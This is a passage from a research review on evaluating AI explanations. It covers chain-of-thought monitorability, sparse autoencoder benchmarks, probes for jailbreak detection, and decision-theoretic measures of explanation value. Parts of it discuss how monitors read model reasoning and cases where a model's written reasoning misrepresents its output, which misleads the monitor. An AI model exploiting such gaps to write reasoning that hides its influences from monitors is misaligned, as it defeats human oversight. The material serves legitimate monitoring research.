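To find out, researchers need to measure both faithfulness and ease of oversight as models change. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this with three small open models, which they trained to use less text because long reasoning is expensive. One method cut off responses at a fixed length, another put a target length in the prompt, and a third rewarded responses for being shorter than others to the same problem. This gave 15 settings to compare with the original models.

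They measured faithfulness by normalized simulatability gain, which this report treats as a measure of simulatability. This gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. They measured monitorability with the intervention score of Guan and colleagues, using a monitor that read only the chain of thought. When the influence was a user's opinions, no monitorability score fell by more than 0.08, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. When it was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim about what most doctors diagnose, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but at the shortest target length they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models.

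Simulatability and monitorability did not reliably change together. With the shortest target, Qwen3-8B's simulatability gain stayed at about 30%, but the share of responses that the monitor classified as ignoring the medical remark rose from 6% to 40%. With the same target, Olmo3-7B's gain fell from 38.4% to 21.5%, while the influence of users' opinions was about as easy to detect as before.

Most of the fall in simulatability came from the models answering less consistently. The original Olmo3-7B, for example, said a patient had diabetes whenever glucose was in the diabetic range and almost never otherwise. After training with a medium target length, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably. No explanation can make a model fully predictable if it gives different answers to the same question. A monitor does not have this problem,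 because it reads the reasoning that led to the response it is judging.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore give good evidence that this faithfulness score can fall without monitorability falling too. They give less evidence about what happens when the text itself describes the model less accurately, because the text was not the main reason the score fell. They also measured faithfulness and monitorability on different tasks.

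Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output and found a partial link between faithfulness and monitorability. In two settings, monitoring improved, the reasoning influenced the output more, and the two agreed more often. On three safety benchmarks, monitors got better at predicting whether a response would be unsafe, but the reasoning's influence, measured by cutting it short, did not increase. The improvement on these benchmarks seems to have come from better agreement. Before training, the model more often wrote that it would comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer, which misled the monitor. A monitor can therefore benefit from reasoning that matches the model's output, even if the reasoning doesn't cause that output.

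### The case for imperfect reasoning text

Supporters of monitoring think a chain of thought can be useful even if it is an incomplete record. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the activations at a single layer, which also represent only part of a model's processing but are still worth studying. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that hidden information can nudge a model towards a harmful choice but is not enough for complex scheming, so the known cases of unfaithful reasoning do little to reduce the value of monitoring.

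METR's experiment provides the strongest evidence for this view. METR checked whether models disclosed the clues, and also gave their reasoning to a detector that was not told whether there had been a clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. Models often failed to acknowledge clues that simply stated the answer, but the detector still caught about 99% of the responses that used them. Reasoning that never mentions a clue may still reveal that the model used it, for example by calculating 8 × 2 + 7 in the middle of an unrelated problem.

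These figures may be too favourable. METR had to instruct the models to use the clues, which made some of the reasoning unnatural. The responses with clues also came from problems the models could not solve, and the others from problems they could, so the detector may have responded to that difference. Even a 3.8% false alarm rate is high for rare behaviour. If 10 of 10,000 responses involve misbehaviour, a detector this good would catch nearly all 10 and raise about 380 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much disruption a false alarm causes. Korbak and colleagues note that an imprecise monitor can still be useful if it is easy to have the model try again.

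Faithfulness can be partial evidence of monitorability. If the reasoning correctly reports what influenced an answer, a monitor has the information it needs, and any remaining failure comes from how the monitor uses it. Li and colleagues accept that imperfect reasoning can be useful, but want researchers to state which of these steps they have tested and which they assume. They give the example of a university auditing a tutoring assistant that defers to supposed experts. Based on the hint study, the university could use the monitor to flag suspect answers in similar cases, but should not show students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answers.

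The disagreement is smaller for some behaviours. METR expects complex plans to be easy to detect, but accepts that simple influences may leave no sign in the reasoning. For example, a job applicant's membership of a protected group may affect how a model rates their résumé without being mentioned. Someone who wants to contest such a decision would most need to know about that influence.

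## Do quality scores for descriptions of a model's internals predict practical use?

An influence that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning may still be visible in its activations. Researchers often look for such influences with sparse autoencoders, which represent activations as a few active features. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers grade sparse autoencoders by proxy measures. Some have compared these grades with performance on practical tasks.

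### Training and grading a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activations at one word, a list *x* of a few thousand numbers, and converts them into the strengths *h* of many more features, often 16,000 or more. It then rebuilds the list from the features alone. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *hᵢ*

where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and people could make little sense of them.

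The same two quantities serve as grades. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, note that most designers of new autoencoders have mainly tried to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active features. Designers also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and check how much worse it predicts the next word:

loss recovered = (*H** − *H*₀) / (*H* − *H*₀)

Here *H* is the model's normal prediction error, *H** is its error with the rebuilt activations, and *H*₀ is its error when zeros replace the activations. Suppose these are 3.0, 3.2 and 12.0. The autoencoder recovers (3.2 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0) = 98% of the loss. The same autoencoder would score 90% against a milder replacement that raised the error only to 5.0.

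Neither grade measures whether the features are meaningful. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, by giving each possible activation its own feature. Those features would explain nothing about the model.

### Predicting where a feature is active

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by OpenAI (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), introduced a score for written descriptions of neurons, the individual units of a network. Others later used the score for sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4 writes a short description of what activates a neuron, based on passages marked with the neuron's activity on each word. From the description alone, a model then predicts the neuron's activity on each word of a passage. The score is the correlation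 between the predicted and real activity. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly.

This is a simulatability test in which the observer is a language model and predicts the activity of one part of the network rather than the network's output. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features with its own automated pipeline would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

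*SAEBench* uses a simpler version. A language model reads a feature's description and 14 passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random, and four are chosen because they activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Always answering "inactive" would score about 71% if none of the random passages activated the feature. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), a widely used autoencoder scores 84%, about 13 percentage points above that baseline.

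A description can predict a feature's activity without revealing what the feature does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might lead the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. The description "active on full stops" would get a high score in both cases.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The first was whether a neuron is active on every text that refers to the described concept and on no others. The second was whether the model uses the neuron to process that concept, in which case changing the neuron should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind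 described.

Sparse autoencoder features should be easier to describe than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, but their descriptions can be wrong in similar ways. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It identified English sentences mentioning living rooms with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations of those sentences. Another feature, described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989.

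Averaging the scores can hide further problems. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that the usual average gives a rare feature as much weight as one that is always active. Suppose 99 features score 0.9 and are each active on 1% of words, while one feature scores 0.5 and is active on 99%. The simple average is about 0.90. Weighting each feature by how often it is active gives 0.70, which is closer to what someone would find when reading the descriptions of the features active in a text.

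### Do better scores mean better performance?

The most direct test is to check, across many autoencoders, whether those with better description scores also perform better in use. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, did this for steering, which means amplifying a feature while a model writes so that its text takes on a concept. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and compared their description scores with their steering scores.

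The steering score comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept (*C*), following the user's instruction (*I*) and fluency (*F*), and the ratings are combined as

steering score = 3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, so is the score, so a method cannot do well by repeating the concept while ignoring the instruction.

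Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.30 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42) between autoencoders' description scores and how well they work for steering. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of the autoencoders, the one with the better description score is also better at steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 active features per word, and there was no clear correlation among those with more than 500.

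They then kept only the features that most changed the model's next-word probabilities when amplified, which at least doubled the average steering score on each language model. They report that the correlation vanished after this selection and conclude that being easy to interpret is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. Their analysis doesn't show this, because it compares description scores with the percentage improvement from selection, not with steering scores after selection. If selection improved every autoencoder by the same percentage, description scores would be unrelated to the improvement but would still predict steering as well as before.

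The other grades have not predicted practical use any better. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tested 13 autoencoders for blocking jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Neither reconstruction error nor the number of active features reliably predicted how well an autoencoder made the model safer while keeping it useful. Extremely poor reconstruction would probably still do harm, but none of the 13 reconstructed that poorly. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no significant improvement over that period in classifiers that used their features. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers note that reconstruction did improve over the same period, so it may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

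Karvonen and colleagues graded more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. One design, Matryoshka, learns broad and specific features together. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures. One of the five was feature absorption, which occurs when a feature for words starting with S, for example, misses some of them because more specific features have taken over. Larger autoencoders generally had better reconstruction and description scores, but for most designs absorption got worse with size, which a developer relying on those usual scores would have missed.

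However, most of the eight measures are proxies, and some are poor. Chanin, who also contributed to *SAEBench*, audited six of its measures. One of them starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender to recognise professions, and measures how much of this bias disappears when the features most associated with gender are removed. When 500 features were removed, scores fell as training went on, as if untrained autoencoders were better than trained ones. Chanin advises against using this measure or a related one, so the Matryoshka design's good results on them are weak evidence of its quality. The audit did not cover absorption.

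Chanin also trained four similar autoencoders three times each from different random starting points. On several measures, a different autoencoder scored best in each round. Such noise weakens correlations, so the true correlation between description scores and steering could be higher than the 0.30 that Wang and colleagues found.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even a score that ranked sparse autoencoders perfectly would not show that the best one is worth using, because a simpler method might work better. *AxBench* compares sparse autoencoders with other methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. The concepts came from automated descriptions of the autoencoders' features, so each had a feature that supposedly represented it.

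Prompting means asking for the concept in words. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights on examples. The difference of averages is the model's average activation on texts with the concept minus its average on texts without it.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
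| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Feature whose description names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen using labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing features by labeled examples instead of by their descriptions greatly improved detection, so the descriptions must often have led to the wrong choice of feature. But choosing by examples did not improve steering. A feature can be active whenever a concept is present without much affecting whether the model writes about that concept, and description scores measure only when a feature is active.

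*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found a similar gap in four models. A coefficient relating features' activity to the output was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering those features, and it had the wrong sign in 21% to 50% of cases. An attribution score that estimates a feature's effect on the output had the right sign in nearly all cases, so scores can predict the direction of steering's effect if they account for what a feature does.

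Wu and colleagues suspected that poor descriptions partly caused the autoencoders' results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by using labeled data instead of a language model to describe features. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features that were active in posts with a certain tag. Steering with the best-matching features was about as good on several forums as LoRA in *AxBench*, but worse than prompting.

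This partly reverses the earlier result. It shows that some features steer well and that better descriptions help find them. It does not show that an autoencoder has a good feature for whatever concept a user needs, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Surprisingly, features chosen only by how well their activity matched the tags steered nearly as well as those that also had to pass a test of their effect on the output. In *AxBench*, choosing features by their activity had not helped. The results may differ because Jørgensen and Hansen could discard concepts that no feature matched well.

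Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on probing, which means training a small classifier (a probe) to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. Companies could use probes to detect harmful requests cheaply. The researchers collected 113 data sets with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or AI-written text. They expected autoencoder features to help most when training examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

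For each data set, the researchers picked whichever of five ordinary types of probe did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. They repeated this with probes built on autoencoder features added to the options. With plenty of good data, an autoencoder probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 data sets, but adding these probes slightly lowered average test performance. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding them did not improve average performance. For mislabeled data and changed texts, the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary one, which did better.

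A weaker comparison could have made autoencoder probes look more useful. They beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of data sets when they could use the whole text and ordinary probes could use only its last word. This fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

Smith and colleagues found much the same when they tried to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on prompts with some jailbreaks and tested them on prompts with others. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit the training data but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

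They trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations, and it too did worse on new jailbreaks than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harmful intent. Reconstruction error adds up all the differences between the original and rebuilt activations, so it can be small even when the information an auditor needs is missing. Partly because of these results, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

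### Faithfulness scores for circuits

Some researchers describe a model's internals in terms of circuits, which are small subnetworks that supposedly carry out a particular task. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's performance on that task when researchers disable the rest of the network. They disable it by replacing its activations with, for example, zeros, averages over many texts, or activations from a different text.

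Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes to how researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness had a large effect on the scores. Suppose the task is to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers replace the activity outside the circuit with its average on similar sentences, those averages may already indicate that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. If they replace it with zeros, the circuit must also provide the information that a name comes next, and may fail.

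Neither procedure is simply wrong. Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement partly determines which task the circuit has to perform, so a faithfulness score means little unless researchers state exactly what they claim the circuit does. Deletion tests for heat maps have a similar problem with the filler that replaces deleted pixels.

Even a reliable score would show only that the circuit reproduces the behaviour. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note that a developer looking for a fault needs to know something more specific than that two layers interact. They argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions and changes it makes possible, and compare these with what standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning achieve.

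### Finding what nobody was looking for

Steering and probing tests start with a known concept, which favours simple methods that learn from labelled examples. An engineer who does not yet know what is wrong with a model has no examples to label. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to help investigate unexplained failures, and audits of models are a similar case.

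In their own project, for example, autoencoder features quickly revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have exploited. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise noticed that a feature that distinguished AI-written from human-written text was mostly active on punctuation. In that data set, the AI-written texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human-written ones with a space.

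Kantamneni and colleagues reached the same conclusion with an ordinary probe by running it on other text and seeing that it too responded most to punctuation, though they had already learned from the autoencoder what to look for. The result shows that the autoencoder wasn't necessary for the discovery, but it doesn't show that the probe would have led to it as quickly. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder can separate many influences that a probe combines into one pattern.

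They found another problem in a data set of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, where a majority vote of three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. On these sentences, a single autoencoder feature matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe did. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones. The feature reproduced fewer of the data set's mistakes, which makes it useful for finding mislabeled examples but no better as a classifier.

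Description scores may matter more for this kind of work than for steering, because people searching through thousands of features use the descriptions to decide which to examine. Someone investigating how a model treats Italians would probably pass over a feature labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". But none of these studies tested whether autoencoders with better description scores lead to more discoveries.

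## How much could an explanation improve a decision?

If an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, the explanation may be poor, the task may have left little room for improvement, or people may already have known what the explanation could have shown them. Most experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they only compare groups of people with each other. Guo and colleagues propose also comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, whose performance is the limit on how well anyone could do at the task. Researchers can estimate this limit before they recruit participants.

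### A doctor, a biopsy and a sign on an X-ray

The framework starts with a decision task, which consists of the actions someone can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state beforehand (the prior), and a function that scores each action in each state (the utility). In the biopsy example, the state is whether the patient has the disease. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. Not ordering one scores 0.5 in either case, because nobody finds out whether the patient has the disease.

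Suppose 30% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else about a patient can expect a score of 0.3 with a biopsy and 0.5 without one. The best policy is therefore never to order a biopsy, which gives a baseline score of 0.5.

Now suppose that 40% of patients have a certain sign on their chest X-ray, and that 65% of these have the disease. Among the other patients the figure is (0.30 − 0.40 × 0.65) / 0.60, or about 7%. The ideal decision-maker is a Bayesian agent, which means that it knows all these probabilities, updates them correctly for each patient and always picks the action with the highest expected score. With information *V*, its average score is

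R(*V*) = E[ max over actions *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* ) ]

where *u* is the utility, *s* is the state and E is the average. Let *X* be everything visible about the patient. The ideal agent orders biopsies only for patients with the sign, so

R(*X*) = 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.56

No doctor with the same information can do better than this on average. Guo and colleagues call the distance between this benchmark and the baseline the theoretic value of explanation:

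theoretic value = R(*X*) − R(nothing) = 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06

The name is confusing because the formula has no term for an explanation. It measures how much anyone could gain by telling patients apart. Guo and colleagues consider this a strength, because a task is a poor test of any explanation if even the ideal agent gains almost nothing from looking at individual cases.

The human-complementary value takes account of what people already know. Let *A* be the decisions that people make without the explanation. The ideal agent now sees those decisions and treats them as evidence:

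human-complementary value = R(*A* and *X*) − R(*A*)

A doctor who never orders a biopsy makes the same decision about every patient, so those decisions provide no information and the full 0.06 can still be gained. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material improved an ideal agent's price estimates by 24.2%. When the agent already had people's own estimates, the same facts added only 9%, so people had evidently used much of the information, but not all of it.

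Finally, the behavioural value is what an experiment measures:

behavioural value = (people's average score with the explanation) − (their average score without it)

The doctor who never orders a biopsy scores 0.50. If an explanation draws attention to the sign and the doctor begins to biopsy half of the patients who have it, the average becomes 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.53. The gain is only 0.03, but that is half of the 0.06 this doctor could have gained at most.

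The ceiling limits people's scores, but an explanation can still raise a score by more than the theoretic value. A doctor who biopsies everyone scores 0.30. An explanation that taught this doctor to biopsy only patients with the sign would add 0.26, more than four times the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues note that this can happen when people do worse than the baseline on their own.

The human-complementary value can also be misleading. A doctor who interprets the sign backwards and biopsies only patients without it would score 0.24 on average. The ideal agent could work out from each decision whether the patient had the sign, so R(*A*) is already 0.56 and the human-complementary value is zero. Yet a correct explanation could more than double this doctor's score. Few doctors are that mistaken, but people do notice relevant information and give it the wrong weight. A low value suggests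 that they don't need help noticing information, but they may still need help using it.

### Why the ideal agent learns nothing from an explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that the ideal agent gains nothing from LIME, SHAP or any other explanation that a program computes from the input and the model's prediction. Anyone who has the input *x* and the prediction *ŷ* could, with enough effort, compute the explanation *z* too. Seeing it therefore can't change the probability of any state:

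P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*)

If the probabilities stay the same, so does the best action. The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s. If someone can produce a new signal from an original one without knowing the state, the new signal is worth no more than the original in any decision task. Economists call the new signal a garbling of the original. The prediction is a garbling of the input, so an ideal agent who sees the input has no use for the model either.

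The theorem implies that explanations can help only by making up for their users' limitations. Some people miss part of the information in front of them, and others form the right beliefs but choose badly. Doctors also don't know exactly how often every combination of features goes with the disease, as the ideal agent does. A doctor may therefore learn a good deal from an explanation that shows a similar patient from the training data, even though the ideal agent would learn nothing from it.

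It also follows that the ceiling is the same for every such explanation. To compare methods, Guo and colleagues ask how well the ideal agent could do with the explanation *Z* alone:

independent value = R(*Z*) − R(nothing)

Researchers used real hospital records to calculate how much four explanations of an X-ray classifier could improve an ideal agent's decisions about heart disease, which they inferred from blood tests. Seeing the patients' data was worth about 0.12 to the ideal agent, roughly 25% of the baseline, so the task left room for explanations to help. Examples of similar patients had a higher independent value than LIME or SHAP, but all four explanations fell far short of 0.12.

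Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how much each method helps people. The independent value is another proxy, and label leakage could inflate it, because an explanation that merely repeated the model's diagnosis would have the same independent value as the diagnosis itself.

Estimating the ceiling from real data is harder than in the invented example. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent that treated each one as its own category would memorise every patient's outcome and get a perfect score. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar X-rays, and they accept a grouping only if the agent does about as well on new patients as on those it learned from. The resulting ceiling applies only to people who see nothing beyond the grouped information. A radiologist who looks at the original images might beat it by noticing something the grouping discarded, and so might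 a doctor who knows something about the patient that isn't in the data.

### When the unknown is a fact about the model

The proof assumes that the same input and prediction always lead to the same explanation, whatever the state. This is true in the biopsy example, because the heat map for a given X-ray doesn't depend on whether the patient turns out to be ill. The assumption may fail in an audit, where the unknown is often a fact about the model itself.

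Suppose an auditor must decide which of two equally likely models learned from toxic comments. Both models continue a polite prompt with the same polite sentence, so even the ideal agent is right only half the time when it sees just the prompt and the output. But a sparse autoencoder might show that a feature for insults is active in only one of the models. The ideal agent knows which model has that feature, so it would now be right every time, and its score would rise from 0.5 to 1.

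The theorem would hold if the agent were also given the model's weights, since a program can compute the features from the weights and the text. But an agent that knows which weights came from which training data would recognise the model at once, so the ceiling would be 1 for every audit of this kind, however difficult, and would no longer help researchers choose between tasks. For questions about a model, it is more informative to measure the gain that the theorem sets to zero, R(*X*, *Ŷ* and *Z*) − R(*X* and *Ŷ*). This is true both for an engineer who asks whether a classifier relies on snow and for a defendant who asks whether an address affected a rating.

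Guo and colleagues ran an audit like this as one of their demonstrations. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then chose one of the two at random to continue each test comment. The auditor saw the comment, the continuation and up to five sparse autoencoder features described in words, and had to judge whether the model was the one trained on toxic comments. Seeing five features raised the auditor's accuracy by 0.04.

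The language model Qwen3-14B simulated a human auditor. It had also written the feature descriptions, which may have made them easier for it to use than for a person. The result is therefore better evidence that researchers can apply the framework to an audit than that these features help human auditors.

The formula for the theoretic value also fails in this set-up. Guo and colleagues assigned the models at random, so a comment by itself gives no information about which model continued it. R(*X*) therefore equals the baseline and the theoretic value is zero, which, taken literally, would have been a reason not to run the study.

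In a real audit, a single model writes all the text, so the auditor can also combine judgments across texts. Suppose the features raised accuracy on single texts from 50% to 54%. A majority vote over 101 independent texts would then be right about 79% of the time, so even a small gain per text could matter a great deal to an auditor.

### What heat maps did for people

The two older studies that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on deceptive texts and on sentiment, tested people. In the first, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by online workers. They were 51.1% accurate on their own, 61.9% when they saw a classifier's answers, and 72.5% when they also saw heat maps of the ten most important words in each review. About half of the reviews were fake, so guessing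 would have scored about 50%, while copying the classifier would have scored 87%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

In the reanalysis, heat maps raised accuracy by 0.10, but maps that highlighted ten random words raised it by 0.07, so most of the benefit apparently came from having a heat map at all.

In Lai and Tan's study, people with real heat maps followed the classifier on 78.7% of reviews, and people with random ones on 73.4%. The classifier was about 87% accurate, so someone who followed it on a random 78.7% of reviews and gave the opposite answer on the rest would be right 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of the time. People with real heat maps did only about one percentage point better, so they can't have had much success in spotting the classifier's mistakes. Telling people the classifier's accuracy, with no heat map, raised their own accuracy to 74.6%.

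If explanations mainly make people follow the AI more often, they should stop helping when the AI is no better than its users. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) created this situation by choosing 50 beer reviews on which their AI was 84% accurate at telling praise from criticism and people alone were 82% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations, even expert-written ones, didn't significantly help with book reviews or law school admission questions either. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis also put the gains from explanations near zero on the beer and book reviews.

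A rough calculation shows how one mechanism could produce both results. Suppose an explanation makes people hand over a fifth of their decisions to the AI, regardless of whether it is right. Their accuracy would rise by 0.2 × (87 − 51) = 7.2 percentage points on the hotel reviews, but only 0.2 × (84 − 82) = 0.4 points on the beer reviews. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

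The beer reviews also show why it is useful to know the ceiling. Bansal and colleagues had picked unambiguous reviews, so a careful reader could in principle have got nearly all of them right. Accuracy could therefore have risen above 89%, but the explanations did not help people improve it. If the ceiling had been 90%, the same result would have been very weak evidence about the explanations.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal agent that must follow an AI as often as they do, to find out whether they follow it too often or in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes/no questions. The AI is right on 45 of the first 50 questions but only 15 of the other 50, so always following it gives 60 right answers. An agent that can tell the two groups apart follows the AI only on the first group.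 It gets 45 right there and 35 on the second group, where the person is right whenever the AI is wrong, for a total of 80.

Now take someone who follows the AI 80 times and gets 62 right. The best possible result for 80 follows is 45 + 9 + 14 = 68, from following the AI on the whole first group and on 30 questions of the second. The losses, as shares of the 20 answers that separate 60 from 80, are

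reliance loss = (80 − 68) / 20 = 60%

discrimination loss = (68 − 62) / 20 = 30%

This person mostly needs to rely on the AI less, which a plain warning might achieve. An explanation that helped them recognise cases where the AI is weak would reduce the discrimination loss. Random heat maps can't do that except by luck, because they contain no information about those cases.

Better-designed explanations may be able to improve decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the human-complementary value into an explanation method called ILIV-SHAP. SHAP scores features by their effect on the prediction, while ILIV-SHAP scores them by their effect on the value of the prediction beyond what people's own decisions already reveal. In an online experiment, people who saw both kinds of score reduced their errors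 more, compared with working alone, than people who saw only SHAP or no explanation. This is some evidence that the content of an explanation matters, although the people who saw both kinds of score were also shown more information.

### Must an explanation let people verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a simpler account of why explanations so often fail. It argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI states that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check it in seconds and solve the maze only if the path is wrong. People can then do better than either they or the AI would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than they are.

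Guo and colleagues cite this argument and disagree with it. The two positions compare as follows.

| | Fok and Weld | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success means | People with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone | People score higher with the explanation than without it |
| A useful explanation | Helps the user verify the answer | Helps the user obtain or apply information about the state |
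| Heat maps | Rarely help with single decisions | Can help, depending on what the user already knows |
| Faithfulness | Largely irrelevant to a single decision | Not guaranteed to be necessary or sufficient |

Fok and Weld support their view with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation made verification possible, and in each of these, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification, and people with the AI did not outperform both. In the other three, people with the AI did outperform both, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. The pattern fits Fok and Weld's view, but they decided themselves which explanations allowed verification. The five successes also come only from mazes and question answering, where answers are unusually easy to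 check, so the type of task may matter as much as the explanation.

Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Guo and colleagues take verifiability to mean that the explanation must directly contain information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. But in Fok and Weld's best example, the explanation is a path through a maze. A program can compute the path from the maze, so to an ideal agent it is as redundant as any heat map. The path helps people because checking a path is easier than finding one, and Guo and colleagues describe the same kind of benefit.

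Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree. They expect a drawing of 90% of the path to still help. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, they expect the path to one exit to help little, while the shortest paths to all three would let people compare the distances.

The real disagreement is about decisions that nobody can verify in advance. In the biopsy example, 35% of patients with the sign are healthy, and nothing on the X-ray shows which. An explanation can still help by moving the doctor's estimate across 0.5, the probability at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile. Suppose a model reports the disease and the doctor puts the probability at 0.65. The heat map then highlights a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. If the model's answer rests on the label and the label has no connection with the disease, the doctor should go back to the prior of 0.30 and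 order no biopsy, even though the diagnosis could still be right. For patients like this one, the average score rises from 0.30 to 0.50.

The doctor did the right thing, according to another of Fok and Weld's arguments. They object to judging people's reliance on an AI by whether it turned out to be correct, because that partly measures luck. They prefer to judge it by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person. By that standard, an explanation can improve reliance by helping the person estimate that likelihood, even if it doesn't establish the correct answer.

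Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a fatal flaw, for example when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. They think this seldom helps, because AI systems often make mistakes for sensible-looking reasons and sometimes give right answers for odd ones. The remaining disagreement is about how often people know enough to recognise a bad reason. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) proves that, without some assumption about what people already know, explanations can improve people's understanding of the model but not of the task or the model's errors.

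The hotel and beer review studies support Fok and Weld's pessimism about single decisions, since highlighting words mostly made people more likely to follow the AI's advice. The ILIV-SHAP experiment gives some support to Guo and colleagues' view. Neither result tests whether explanations help people find faults in a model or audit it. Fok and Weld exclude those uses from their argument and suggest that explanations may be better suited to them.

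### Choosing the score

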